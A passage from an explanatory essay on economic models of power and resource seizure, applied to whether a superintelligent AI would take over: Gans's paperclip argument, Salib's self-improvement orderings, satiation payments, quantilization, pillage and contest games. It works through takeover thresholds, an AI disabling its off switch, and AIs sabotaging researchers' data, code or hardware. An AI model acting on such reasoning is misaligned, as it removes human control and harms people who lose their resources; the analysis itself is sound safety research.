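which adds a faint linear desire to the bounded function in the table. With 10 units for certain, it wants a 58% chance of success before it gambles for 100 units, compared with 63% without the extra term. For a million units, it gambles on a chance of 0.064%. An experimenter who tested it only with small prizes would conclude that it was safely risk-averse.

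### Satisfying cheap preferences

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests looking for things that an AI wants and people can easily provide. For example, a model might have learned to want high scores from its grader. Developers could promise it a top score on every task unless they caught it undermining their control, and add a small bonus for good work so that it kept trying.

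Suppose the promised score gives the AI 99% of the utility it could get by taking over, and it thinks the developers have a 90% chance of keeping their word. It then has reason to attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%. The calculation is the same as for wages, except that the reward is a number on a computer, which the AI can't use to buy anything.

The developers first have to find out what the AI wants. When Redwood tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model mostly denied having preferences of its own, which might have been true, mistaken or an attempt to give the expected answer. Satisfying the preferences that take few resources could also give the ambitious ones more influence. In Redwood's example, 90% of an AI's preferences take few resources to satisfy and 10% are ambitious. Once the AI has everything else it wants, it acts on its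 ambition, although the fear of losing what the developers give it still restrains it.

Forethought prefers to pay an AI in money or computing time rather than points, because an AI that cares about points might also want paperclips, and the points wouldn't stop it from risking everything for more paperclips. Resources help with almost any goal, so training an AI to be risk-averse about resources is more likely to affect how it pursues whatever goals it has.

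### Why a million paperclips might not be enough

Another way to limit the resources an AI seeks is to give it a finite target. Gans recounts Bostrom's argument that even this could fail. An AI with the goal of making at least a million paperclips may count a million and still not be completely sure of the count, so it makes more. If the goal is exactly a million, extra paperclips would miss the target, so it spends resources on recounting and on computers that can check the count more thoroughly.

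Suppose the AI's utility is 1 if there are at least a million paperclips and 0 otherwise. This utility is bounded, and paperclips beyond the first million add nothing to it. But the AI's expected utility equals its probability of success, so it benefits from anything that raises that probability. If it is uncertain whether it has succeeded, more resources can still help it after it has made a million paperclips.

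Let the AI start with a 1% chance of having failed, and suppose each unit of resources halves that chance. Unit number *n* then raises the probability of success by

0.01 / 2ⁿ.

Each extra unit adds some reward, so if the AI loses nothing by taking units, it takes them all. If the stock is 100 units, the last one adds less than 10⁻³², but the AI still prefers having it to leaving it for someone else.

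This changes if each unit the AI takes lowers its utility by even one millionth. The thirteenth unit is still worth taking because its benefit is about 1.2 millionths, but the fourteenth's is only about 0.6 millionths, so the AI stops after 13. How well this penalty limits what the AI takes depends on how quickly resources remove the doubt. The next table compares the first case with one in which *n* units reduce the chance of failure to 1% divided by *n* + 1.

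| Cost of a unit | Units taken if each halves the doubt | Units taken if doubt is 1% / (*n* + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | all | all |
| One millionth | 13 | 99 |
| One billionth | 23 | 3,161 |

If the AI's doubt falls quickly, making the cost a thousand times smaller adds only ten units, but if its doubt falls slowly, the AI might use up everything people need before it stops.

Doubt gives an AI a reason to take resources only if those resources could reduce the doubt. An AI might suspect that its cameras, its counters and everything it could ever build to check them give false readings. If nothing it does could change the chance of that, the suspicion gives it no reason to take anything. Bostrom's argument therefore works only if the AI always has another useful check to make and gives no weight to the resources the check uses.

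Some AIs might be designed to let a human decide whether they had finished. Gans notes that an AI could stop when told to if it completely trusted the human's judgement. With any less trust, it would have a reason to check that judgement as well.

The argument is about resources that the AI can take safely. A finite target can strongly deter the AI from trying to take resources when the attempt might fail. Suppose the AI has a 99% chance of success if it does nothing more, and a failed attempt to seize everything would ruin the project. Even if winning would make success certain, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 99%. After the AI uses 13 free units to check its work, that threshold rises to about 99.9999%. By contrast, an AI with linear utility that holds 10 of the 100 units would fight if its chance of winning were above 10%.

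That caution disappears if the AI can't reach its target peacefully. If it can peacefully get only enough metal for half a million paperclips, its sure share is worth nothing to it, so p* is zero. It would try to seize the rest however low its chance of success, even though its reward is bounded and its target is finite.

Targets that have to last are also risky. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of a superintelligence that only wants a particular car to be red. It could spend extra energy checking the colour and building defences to stop anyone from ever repainting it. An AI that had to keep the car red for ever would have much more to gain from controlling people than one that only had to ensure it was red at noon today, because somebody would probably repaint it eventually.

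### Settling for good enough

If the trouble comes from always wanting a slightly higher probability, an obvious remedy is to have the AI accept an option that is good enough instead of maximising. The economist Herbert Simon called this "satisficing". A satisficing AI might accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of producing a million paperclips. In the example, it could stop without using more resources.

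The AI could also take everything, since that plan is good enough too. The same problem arises with the agent that is satisfied with four units but holds ten. A rule that accepts both plans doesn't determine which one the AI will choose.

Designers could also require the AI to choose the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources. If they asked for a 99.9999% chance of success, the AI would then take 14 units and stop. But it would now be minimising resource use, so the result would depend on what the designers counted as a resource. If they forgot to count water, the AI might choose a plan that saved steel by diverting a town's water.

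The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization, which makes extreme plans unlikely without anyone having to list what is wrong with them. The AI starts with the plans that people might use for the task and the probability of each. It ranks them by expected utility and picks one at random from, say, the best 10%, in proportion to their original probabilities.

Suppose a person has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing a plan that involves seizing everyone's steel. Even if all such plans rank in the top 10%, an AI that picks from that 10% chooses one only one time in 100,000. In general, an AI that picks from the top fraction *f* can't make any kind of plan more than 1/*f* times as likely as it was to begin with. An unbounded utility function might put the most dangerous plans at the top of the ranking, but it can't raise their probability above this limit.

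The protection weakens with repetition. If the AI makes 100,000 independent choices, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. Picking from a smaller fraction gives better plans on average but a weaker guarantee. The method also depends on the original set of plans, which may include plenty of good ones for a task that people already do fairly safely. If nobody knows how to do the task, the set may contain almost no plans that work, and the AI would have to pick from a very small fraction to find one.

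## Would such an AI build the power to take everything?

Gans argues that a paperclip AI would not build this power if it could do so only by switching on a second AI that it couldn't control. It would then be in the same position as the people who made it, so it would leave the second AI off. This reasoning suits an AI that would rather keep what it has than gamble on getting much more, but an AI with a linear, unbounded goal would take that gamble even if its chance of winning were very low.

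### When switching on an AI means losing everything

In economics, the principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone with different goals to act in your interest. Employers deal with it through bonuses, monitoring and contracts, which all work imperfectly. Gans doesn't think such tools could rule out a disaster with a superintelligent AI, so he looks at the decision to switch one on.

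Suppose an initial agent with strength *s* can switch on an AI with strength *s*ₐ. In Gans's definition, there is a control problem if three conditions hold:

1. The initial agent and the AI have different interests.
2. The amount of the resource that the AI wants is greater than *F*(*s*), the total held by agents no stronger than the initial agent.
3. The AI is stronger, so *s*ₐ > *s*.

An initial agent that switches on such an AI loses everything in the jungle equilibrium. Suppose Ana has strength 0.5, and the people no stronger than her hold 5 units in total. She switches on an AI that has strength 0.6 and wants 8 units. It takes everything within its reach, including everything Ana has. If it wanted only 4 units, it could get them all from people weaker than Ana. It might still rob her, but the conditions would no longer guarantee it.

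An off switch doesn't necessarily help. Gans discusses a model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which an AI lets a person keep its off switch because the person may know something it doesn't. That AI wants what the person wants, so the first condition fails and there is no control problem. But a paperclip maker would have a reason to disable the switch.

The definition doesn't require the initial agent to be human, so an AI that switches on a stronger AI can also have a control problem.

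### Why the paperclip AI would refrain

Gans makes two assumptions about how an AI improves:

- **A1:** An AI can improve itself only by employing one or more other AIs with targeted goals.
- **A2:** Increasing power requires capabilities for accumulating power.

Together, they mean that an AI that wants more power has to switch on a power-accumulation AI, a specialist whose goal is to increase its ability to take resources from others. It might tear down buildings for their metal, for example. Gans contrasts this with a research AI, which would improve the technology for making paperclips.

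Under A1 and A2, only a power-accumulation AI would ever switch on another power-accumulation AI (Proposition 3). In the proof, a paperclip AI has a strength of 0, so any power-accumulation AI it switched on would soon become stronger than it. The new AI would want only power, so it would spend everything it could get on more power, including the paperclip AI's resources, and give nothing back. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips, so it leaves the power-accumulation AI off and makes at least some.

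For this to work, the specialist only has to overpower its parent, not take over the world, so Proposition 3 doesn't require the conditions under which Proposition 2 predicts full power. If those conditions do hold, the specialist would eventually overtake any parent, and even a powerful AI would have reason to leave it switched off.

Research AIs are exempt because they don't gain power. The paperclip AI can refuse to give them resources, and they can't take any. They won't switch on a power-accumulation AI either, because Proposition 3 also applies to them. A paperclip AI could therefore learn to make paperclips out of almost anything and still be unable to seize the material.

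Gans concludes that such an AI would get its resources by voluntary trade and couldn't make humans worse off. But trade can hurt people who aren't part of it. If the AI buys most of the world's steel, the mills gain, but builders pay more for steel.

The proof also relies on the AI keeping what it earns. In a jungle, anyone can take from an agent with a strength of 0. If people took whatever the AI earned, it would make no paperclips with or without the specialist, and it would have nothing to lose by switching the specialist on. Gans suggests that an AI might respect property rights because it gains more from their protection than it would from breaking them. That is plausible for a weak AI, but it requires a legal system, which the jungle model lacks.

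### Does more power require a second AI?

The case for A1 comes from the division of labour. Charles Babbage proposed in 1832 that mental work benefits from specialisation, and Gans sees good economic reasons to expect the same of AIs. But those reasons show only that specialists work faster or better. An AI that can gain power by itself, even inefficiently, can avoid the dangerous specialist.

In the earlier example where reaching a strength of *s* used up 2*s*² units, the AI took everything and had 8 units left for paperclips. If working alone doubled the units used up by every step, the AI would still take everything and would have 6 units left.

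Gans recognises this weak point. A1 rests on the idea that an AI that reprograms itself becomes a different entity, which might not keep its old goals. He says he can't answer in his paper whether a single, integrated AI could improve itself and keep its original goal. If it could, it would have no separate specialist to fear, and Proposition 2 would apply again. Gans (2018) repeats the concession for a wider audience in *AI and the paperclip problem*, writing that Bostrom's apocalypse might happen if AIs can "just do it".

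Some improvements seem unlikely to change an AI's goals much, such as moving to faster processors, collecting better information about the world or building narrow tools that have no goals of their own. An AI's existing abilities might also be enough to overpower people before it could design a more capable AI that it trusted. Gans's model excludes this by starting the AI with a strength of 0 and allowing it only one way to gain more.

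Research is also hard to separate from power. An AI that studies how to break buildings down into usable metal learns something about how to attack them. If the paperclip AI can use knowledge from research to take things, the exemption for research AIs allows the power that Proposition 3 was supposed to rule out.

In 2026, AI systems help to build their successors. Willison (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard's complaint that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses its top model for research on frontier AI. This partly fits A1, since the improvement is a new system. But the new system is usually another general-purpose model, not a specialist with one narrow goal. The same model might help with chemistry, write software and find ways to break into computers, so a developer can't easily enable its research abilities without also enabling abilities it could use to seek power. The practice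 is weak evidence about whether an AI would refrain from building the power to take everything, because people decide whether to train the next model.

### Could the parent give its offspring a safer goal?

The other weak point Gans names is the specialist's goal. His proof assumes that the specialist wants unlimited power, so it can always use more and never has anything to spare. The parent's restraint depends on this assumption. Suppose the paperclip AI has earned 1 unit, humans hold 10, and full power uses up 2. A specialist that wanted only to be stronger than everyone else could stop after using 2, leaving 9 of the 11 units. If it had to hand over whatever it didn't need, the parent would have 9 units instead of 1 and would switch it on.

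The parent could instead tell the specialist to gain enough power to take the resources, then hand them over and stop. Gans answers, much as in the argument about the million paperclips, that the specialist can't be certain that it has enough power or that nobody will need it again. Switching itself off might be irreversible, so it stays on and keeps gathering power, using resources that its parent wanted for paperclips. In *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, a Digitopoly blog post about the paper, Gans adds that the specialist might see a parent with an off switch as a threat.

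This gives the two AIs a conflict of interest, but the parent could still gain. In the example, the specialist could waste 7 of the 9 units on unnecessary power, and the parent would still get 2 units, twice what it had before. The parent would refuse only if it expected the specialist to waste more than 8 units or to keep everything. Its decision depends on how much their interests differ, but Gans's first condition treats a slight difference the same as a complete one.

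An AI might also find it easier than people do to give its goal to the AIs it builds. Nobody knows how to write down everything that humans value, but an AI whose goal is already code could copy that code. This would be easy if the goal were in a separate module, like the utility function the programmer writes in Bostrom's book, but a trained system may have no such module.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) examines what an AI could copy. He reaches a conclusion similar to Gans's but considers A1 too strong an assumption. He also objects that Gans simply assumes an AI couldn't solve the alignment problem, which here means ensuring that a more capable AI shares the first AI's goals. Salib tries to show that solving the problem would be about as hard for an AI as it is for people.

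In his first case, a paperclip AI builds a better one and gives it a copy of its objective function, the formula that scores its performance. If each AI gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, the two are competitors. The new AI is more capable and would score higher with the first AI out of the way.

The parent could avoid this by having both AIs work for a single shared score. But a trained AI may not care about its score, as with the agent that learned to go right instead of getting the coin. Suppose training rewarded the parent for making paperclips, and the parent learned to value bending metal into their shape. Its offspring trains on the same score, discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient, and learns to value casting. The offspring scores higher, but the parent sees it as a rival that wastes metal by casting it. The parent can't copy the value it places on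 bending into the offspring, because that value is spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.

An exact copy of the AI would have the same learned goal, but Salib thinks it could still be a competitor. Training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself, so its goal may be to maximise the metal that *it* bends. Two copies with that goal would compete for the same metal. He also points out that large groups can behave in ways none of their members intended, as corporations and governments do.

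So it matters whether an AI wants to make paperclips itself or just wants them to exist. Bostrom's paperclip maker wants as many as possible and has no reason to care who makes them. A stronger copy that took all its steel would be an ally, and Gans's first condition would fail. In Gans's model of power, however, the AI's payoff depends on the resources it holds itself, so an offspring that took them would leave it worse off even if the offspring made more paperclips.

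Faster hardware gets around most of these difficulties, and Salib accepts that it would be relatively low-risk for the AI. But he says the AI might need to do something as conspicuous as building a semiconductor factory, which people could notice. He also suspects that much greater speed could change an AI's priorities. Readers proposed that an AI could change itself gradually and restore a backup if its goals began to shift. Salib, posting as petersalib on the AI Alignment Forum, answered that an AI whose goals had already changed would want to keep the new ones. He allowed that an AI might predict such a change just before it happened, but doubted it could do so without understanding its own workings.

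### Gambling on an unreliable successor

An AI may build a successor even if it can't be sure that the successor will share its goal. In the Digitopoly post, Gans writes that a paperclip AI would have to be "100 percent certain" of keeping control. Few agents require certainty before taking a risk, and an AI that maximises expected utility requires it only if success would bring no benefit.

Suppose the AI can either make 10 paperclips for certain or build a successor that will make a billion if it is faithful and none if it isn't. The AI will build the successor if the chance that the successor is faithful is above p*, the threshold from the previous section, with 10 paperclips as the sure share and a billion as the prize. For a linear AI, p* is 10 divided by a billion, or one in 100 million. The next table compares the linear AI with other AIs. Its last column assumes that the AI has only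 a 5% chance of making its 10 paperclips if it does nothing, perhaps because people are likely to shut it down first.

| Utility of *x* paperclips | Lowest acceptable chance if 10 are certain | Lowest acceptable chance if 10 have a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 billion |
| log(1 + *x*) | 12% | 0.6% |
| 1 − e^(−*x*/10) | 63% | 3% |
| 1 − e^(−*x*/1,000,000,000) | 1 in 63 million | 1 in 1.3 billion |

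Gans's argument therefore gives the least protection against the linear, unbounded reward that prompted the worry. An AI whose utility levels off after a few dozen paperclips might well not build the successor, but the last row confirms that a distant ceiling on utility makes little difference.

An AI that shares human values might also hesitate, for a different reason. If it thinks that people or other AIs with similar values may solve the problem later, it can leave the problem to them. A paperclip maker can't do this, because probably no one else will build a successor that wants paperclips.

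The last column shows why restraint also depends on what the AI expects to happen if it does nothing. Salib notes that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. He sees this as a reason for an AI to oppose the development of better models, but it could equally lead the AI to gamble, however poor the odds, if it has nothing to lose.

These thresholds assume that an unfaithful successor produces nothing of value to its parent. If an unfaithful successor would still make a few thousand paperclips before turning to something else, even the cautious AI in the third row would build it.

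Gans expects an AI to understand the control problem and therefore leave a dangerous AI off, yet in the blog post he assumes that some human will switch on a superintelligent AI despite that problem. The human might be careless or might not understand the risk. But a human who understood it could also decide that the possible benefits were worth the risk, and so could an AI.

### Waiting for a trustworthy successor

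*Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, gives the usual reason to expect self-improvement. An AI can probably get more of whatever it wants by becoming smarter, so an AI that can improve itself probably will. Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which an AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising that an improved AI could be a threat, and aligning an improved AI with its own goals.

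| Order of the abilities | What the AI does | Danger to humans, in Salib's first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Works on both problems before improving | Low |
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves without pausing | High |
| Align first, then the others in either order | Improves as soon as it can, without pausing | High |

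Salib considers the first order by far the most likely because he expects AIs to solve easier problems first. To recognise the threat, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it needs that understanding and advanced knowledge of machine learning. Alignment looks harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than a capable and aligned one. Salib finds the same order among people. Most can understand the danger, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

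He predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the AIs make the decisions. Continued progress wouldn't refute this as long as people still make them.

Salib argues that it would be good news if alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, because people would probably solve alignment soon too. But an AI needs to align its successor only with its own goal. If that goal is simple, such as making paperclips, the AI might manage it while people were still struggling to specify human values. Fear of a bad successor would then hold back an AI with humane values for longer than a paperclip maker. A simple goal would help less if the hard part is getting a trained system to reliably adopt any chosen goal.

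A linear AI has more reason to pause than to refuse permanently. Suppose a successor built today has a 1% chance of being faithful, and a year of research would raise the chance to 90%. The linear AI would accept the 1% if it had no alternative, but it does better to wait unless it thinks the chance of being stopped during that year is at least about 99%. The AI in the third row of the previous table would refuse today's successor and build next year's. So the two AIs might behave the same way at first, and both would eventually build the successor if they could make it reliable enough.

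Competition could shorten the wait. Salib suggests that people keep developing AI despite the danger partly because each group fears that others will get ahead. He thinks AIs might cooperate more easily, since they could show each other their code or reason about exact copies of themselves. It's also possible that only a few AIs could self-improve at first.

People could still build a more powerful AI while those few held back. Salib raises the possibility that the AIs would prevent this by corrupting researchers' data, putting bugs in their code or damaging their hardware. That might stop a superintelligence from emerging, but only because AIs had gained the power to override people's decisions. An AI that refuses to build a successor may still be willing to use the power it already has.

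In his column, Gans says the greater risk is that someone deliberately creates an AI with the goal of acquiring power. Proposition 3 doesn't rule this out, because it covers only what AIs choose to switch on. The person would face the same control problem as a paperclip AI, but might not realise it, or might think the gamble worthwhile.

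## What restrains a strong agent whose wants have no limit?

An agent that always wants more may still leave something for others if it can reach only a few of them, if they can combine against it, if the outcome of a fight is uncertain, or if it gains more by letting them work and trade. The basic jungle model leaves out all these restraints. Most of them work only while the strongest agent's lead is moderate, so they might not restrain an AI far stronger than everyone else.

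### Limited reach

Even the strongest agent may be unable to rob everyone at once. Piccione and Rubinstein (2004), in *The curse of wealth and power*, assume that each agent can seize the wealth of at most one weaker agent. Every agent always wants more, and they all choose their victims at the same time. The taker gets the victim's own wealth and anything the victim has just seized. If two agents choose the same victim, only the stronger gets anything. Each seizure also costs the taker a small amount, *c*.

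Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo, from strongest to weakest, hold 5, 3 and 2 units, and each robbery uses up *c* = 0.1 units of the robber's holdings. Ana prefers to rob Ben whatever he does, because he has at least 3 units and Cleo has at most 2. Ben knows that Ana will take anything he seizes, so he doesn't use 0.1 units to rob Cleo. Ana ends up with 7.9 units, Ben with nothing and Cleo with her original 2.

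So the weakest agent ends up richer than the second strongest. Piccione and Rubinstein prove a similar result for any larger number of agents. If the stronger agents start out richer and *c* is small enough, then in every equilibrium the second strongest agent can expect to end up with less than some weaker agent.

With more than three agents, an equilibrium may require some of them to choose their victims at random, which Piccione and Rubinstein admit is hard to interpret as a description of behaviour. But the strongest agent picks the second strongest with probability at least 1 − *c*/*a*, where *a* is the poorest agent's wealth. If *c* is 0.1 and the poorest agent has 2 units, that probability is at least 95%.

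Cleo is safe only because Ben is afraid of Ana. If Ana could take Ben's original 3 units but not what he had seized, he would rob Cleo, and the three would end up with 8, 2 and 0 before costs. The result also depends on who starts out rich. With five equally rich agents, there is an equilibrium in which the second strongest does better than everyone weaker.

The strongest agent, Ana, would take everything if the rules of this model let her. She would rob Cleo too if she had a second turn. She would also gain by paying Ben 0.2 units to collect Cleo's wealth for her, but the model has no such payments.

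### Coalitions of the weak

In *Pillage and property* (2006), Jordan lets any group take from any less powerful group, without losses and with no doubt about who would win. He calls this a pillage game. A group becomes more powerful when all its members get richer, and gaining a member never makes it less powerful. A change succeeds if those who would gain are more powerful, before the change, than those who would lose, and no one else affects the outcome.

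The simplest version treats wealth as the only source of power. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo share a total wealth of 1. If Ana has more than half, she can take everything. If she has less than half, Ben and Cleo can combine to rob her. If she has exactly half and the others have a quarter each, neither side can overpower the other.

Ana could still rob Ben if Cleo stayed out of it, because Ana has half the wealth and Ben has only a quarter. But Ana would then have three quarters and could rob Cleo too. If Cleo foresees this, she has a reason to defend Ben.

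Game theorists express this kind of foresight with a stable set, a collection of allocations in which none can overturn another. Every allocation outside the set can be overturned by at least one inside it. Rowat and Kerber (2014), in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*, report that the stable set for this game contains three kinds of allocation: one person has everything, two people have half each, or one has half and the other two have a quarter each.

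Coalitions can therefore protect the weak even though everyone always wants more. But the protection is fragile, because if Ana's share rose from 50% to 51%, she could take the rest.

*Asymmetric majority pillage games* (Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara, 2023) gives each agent a fixed inborn strength and defines a group's power as the sum of its members' inborn strengths and wealth. Suppose total wealth is still 1, and Ben and Cleo have inborn strengths of 1.8 and 1.7. The next table applies the paper's conditions to different values of Ana's inborn strength.

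| Ana's inborn strength | What Ben and Cleo can do together | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Rob Ana even if she has everything | Any two people share equally and the third gets nothing |
| 2.3 | Rob Ana even if she has everything | No stable set exists |
| 3 | Rob Ana only if she has less than three quarters | The only allocation that nobody can overturn gives Ana everything |
| 5 | Nothing, even if they have all the wealth | Ana can take everything from any starting point |

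In the first row, an equal split between Ben and Cleo lasts because Ana can't overpower either of them alone. Cleo has a power of 2.2, counting her half of the wealth, and Ana has 2. When Ana's strength is 2.3, she can take Cleo's half while Ben does nothing, and no division of the wealth is stable. Kerber and colleagues describe this as inequality eventually eliminating the stable set without first shifting it in favour of the strong.

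In the third row, Ben and Cleo together would still be stronger than Ana if she had no wealth, by 4.5 to 3. But she is stronger than either of them alone, so their alliance works only if each defends the other. In the last row, even defending each other doesn't help them.

All this assumes that a group's strength is the sum of its members' strengths. Rowat and Kerber also discuss a version in which a group is only as strong as its richest member. If Ana has 0.4 and the others have 0.3 each, Ben and Cleo gain no strength by joining forces, and Ana can rob them both. An exactly equal division is safe, because nobody is stronger than anyone else.

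### Fights with an uncertain winner

In the models so far, everyone knows who would win. A contest function gives each side a chance instead. If two sides have forces *x* and *y*, the side with force *x* wins with probability

*x*ᵐ / (*x*ᵐ + *y*ᵐ),

where *m* measures how decisive a difference in force is. Suppose Ana has 2 units of resources and Ben has 1, they fight with everything they have, and the winner gets all 3 units.

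| *m* | Ana's chance of winning | Ana's expected holding | Ben's expected holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 1.76 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 67% | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 89% | 2.67 | 0.33 |

On average, Ana gains from the fight only if *m* is above 1. If *m* is below 1, Ben gains, because he risks 1 unit to win 2 and his chance of winning is better than one in three.

If a struggle divides the resources instead of giving them all to one side, the percentages can also stand for shares. Ana's share is (*x*/*y*)ᵐ times Ben's. Suppose the shares from each round become the forces in the next. When *m* is 3, a lead of 2 to 1 grows to 8 to 1 and then to 512 to 1. When *m* is 0.5, it shrinks to about 1.4 to 1 and then to 1.2 to 1. In this example, anarchy gives way to dominance by one side when *m* is above 1, and the two sides move towards equality when it is below 1.

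Houba and Luttens credit Hirshleifer (1995) with the seminal analysis of how anarchy emerges and breaks down. They also cite Skaperdas (1992), who studied the trade-off between producing things and coercing people and found that voluntary exchange is possible even when nobody can enforce property rights.

*The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017) uses contest functions to model the growth of empires. Rulers can attack neighbouring kingdoms, and the winner takes the loser's whole kingdom, along with its borders. If *m* is above 1 and at least three kingdoms remain, every ruler prefers to attack. The richest ruler gains from fighting all the others in turn, and does better to attack two rivals separately than to wait until one has absorbed the other. Since someone will fight to the finish, even a poor ruler does better to attack than to wait. The wars end when one ruler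 holds all the kingdoms connected by a chain of neighbours.

When *m* is above 1, someone still ends up with everything, but uncertainty means that ruler may not be the one who started out strongest.

Peace is possible when *m* is below 1. A poor ruler would gain from fighting a rich one, but would gain more by letting the others fight first and then attacking the winner. If one war would lead to more until only one ruler was left, nobody may want to start it. Peace is more likely when the kingdoms are similar in size. If one ruler is rich enough, all the others want to fight for that kingdom, and a single ruler again ends up with everything. Dziubiński and colleagues also consider wars in which the winner captures territory gradually, which end with a single ruler whether *m* is above or below 1.

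The rulers in this model want as many resources as possible on average, so their utility is linear and has no upper limit. An agent whose utility levels off could refuse fights that these rulers would accept. With *u*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*), Ana would risk her 2 units for all 3 only if her chance of winning were above 91%, so she would not fight even when *m* is 3 and her chance is 89%. With linear utility, she would fight at any chance above 67%.

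### Trade under threat

A strong agent may prefer to trade for things it can't seize. In the earlier example from Houba and Luttens, where two agents shared 4 units of each of two goods, the stronger agent seized one bundle and then traded for a better one.

How much the weaker agent keeps depends on who has more bargaining power. It ended up with only ¾ of a unit of each good because the stronger agent could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the weaker agent can make the offer instead, it ends up with about 1.7 units of each. The stronger agent then can't expect to gain from the trade, so it simply seizes the bundle it likes best. Between these extremes, the weaker agent's share falls as the stronger agent's bargaining power grows.

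Even the best of these outcomes gives the weaker agent less than half. The agents couldn't settle on 2 units of each good apiece, because the stronger one could seize a bundle it prefers. A weaker agent that understands this avoids any trade that would leave its goods open to seizure.

The weaker agent keeps something because the stronger one can't seize every bundle. Both agents always want more of both goods, so the stronger one would never stop taking because it had enough. If it could seize everything, the weaker agent would have nothing to bargain with, and the only equilibrium would leave the weaker agent with nothing.

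### Living off other people's work

If people must work to produce goods, a strong agent can lose by taking too much. Suppose they produce 10 × (1 − *t*) units when a ruler takes a fraction *t* of their output. The ruler gets 10 × *t* × (1 − *t*), which is highest when *t* is one half. People then produce 5 units, of which they keep 2.5 and the ruler takes 2.5. The ruler would like more, but taking a higher fraction would bring in less.

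*The Market and the Jungle* (Carbajal, Gallardo and Martinelli, 2026) cites a similar argument by the economist Mancur Olson, that coercion can sustain an economic order when those who use it have a stake in what people produce. It also cites research on eastern Congo, where armed groups set up systems of taxation and protection, and some forms of armed rule made households better off.

Their own model examines how the prospect of coercion affects people's choice of work. Each person chooses an occupation, which determines what they can produce and consume. In the market version, people then trade at prices they take as given, and a public authority enforces the deals. In the jungle version, a lottery ranks everyone by strength after they have chosen their occupations. Each person, from strongest to weakest, can then rearrange everyone's work and goods as long as nobody stronger ends up worse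 off.

If people have the same occupations in the jungle and the market, their total benefit is at least as high in the market. Suppose a tool is worth 10 units of money to Ana and 6 to Ben. In the market, Ana ends up with it whoever owns it at the start, because she can offer Ben enough to make him sell. In the jungle, the stronger of the two keeps it. If that is Ben, he has no reason to give it up, since nobody can enforce a promise to pay him. If each is equally likely to be stronger, the tool provides an average benefit of 8 in the jungle and 10 in the market.

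People may choose different occupations in the market than in the jungle. Carbajal and colleagues show that the market still does at least as well in total if everyone can do any work there that they could do in the jungle, and nobody can shift prices by changing what they do. Discrimination can violate the first condition, and monopoly can violate the second. Some people might then prefer the jungle. If everyone is identical, nobody prefers a jungle equilibrium in which all make the same choice, even if people can influence prices.

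None of this makes the strongest person hold back once the lottery is over. Only what people can produce and consume limits her, and the model assumes both are finite. The lottery gives people a reason to want a market beforehand, when nobody knows who will be strongest. Someone who already knew she would be strongest might choose the jungle. In the example, if Ana owned the tool, Ben would get no benefit from it in a market but would get 6 in a jungle where he was sure to be stronger.

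### Taking only with a reason

Strong people sometimes have to justify taking what they want. A senior manager who wants a colleague's office may have to explain why he should have it. In *Equilibrium in a Civilized Jungle*, Rubinstein and Yıldız (2021) add this requirement to the model in which each person gets one house. Society accepts certain criteria for ranking people, such as wealth, intelligence or education, as grounds for a claim. To claim a house, a person must rank above everyone else who wants it, including the occupant, on at least one of these criteria. If several people can do this on different criteria, the strongest of them gets the house.

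Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo, from strongest to weakest, all like the house on the hill best, then the one by the river and then the one in the woods. If need is the only accepted reason, and Cleo has the greatest need and Ana the least, Cleo gets the hill, Ben the river and Ana the woods, regardless of their strength.

Now suppose seniority also counts, and Ben is the most senior, followed by Ana. Ben and Cleo can both justify a claim to the hill, and Ben gets it because he is stronger. Ana gets the river because she is stronger than Cleo and can justify her claim by seniority, which leaves Cleo the woods. If strength became an accepted reason, Ana would get the hill and the ordinary jungle equilibrium would return.

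If anyone can justify a claim just by saying who they are, the strongest person can meet a demand for reasons and still take what she wants. The demand restrains her only if some of the reasons she might give are unacceptable.

Such rules can also make things worse. Rubinstein and Yıldız give one example with no equilibrium and another whose only equilibrium is inefficient. They prove that the ordinary jungle equilibrium remains an equilibrium, and so an efficient one exists, if power is consistent with the accepted criteria in the following sense. Ben must be stronger than Cleo whenever, for every criterion, someone weaker than Ben ranks at least as high as Cleo.

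Two features make the model less reassuring about an agent with unlimited wants. Each person has room for only one house, so the strongest couldn't take every house even without reasons. The model also assumes that everyone obeys the rules, without explaining what would stop the strongest from ignoring them.

### If an AI were far stronger than everyone else

Several of these restraints would weaken as an AI's lead grew. An AI that could run many copies of itself might reach everyone at once. By the arithmetic in the table of inborn strengths, a coalition of all people would fail if the AI's strength exceeded their combined strength plus all wealth.

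The risk of losing a fight would also shrink as the AI's advantage grew. Suppose an AI and its opponents have equal resources and *m* is 0.5, so that force isn't very decisive. The AI has a 91% chance of winning if it uses its resources 100 times as effectively as its opponents, and a 99% chance if it uses them 10,000 times as effectively. For any *m* above zero, a large enough advantage brings the chance of winning arbitrarily close to 100%.

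Losses from fighting could still make a deal possible. Suppose people and an AI have 10 units to divide, a war would destroy 2 of them, and the winner would take the other 8. Each side wants to get as much as possible on average.

| AI's chance of winning | AI expects from war | People expect from war | What people keep in a deal that suits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 4 | 4 to 6 |
| 90% | 7.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.8 |
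| 100% | 8 | 0 | 0 to 2 |

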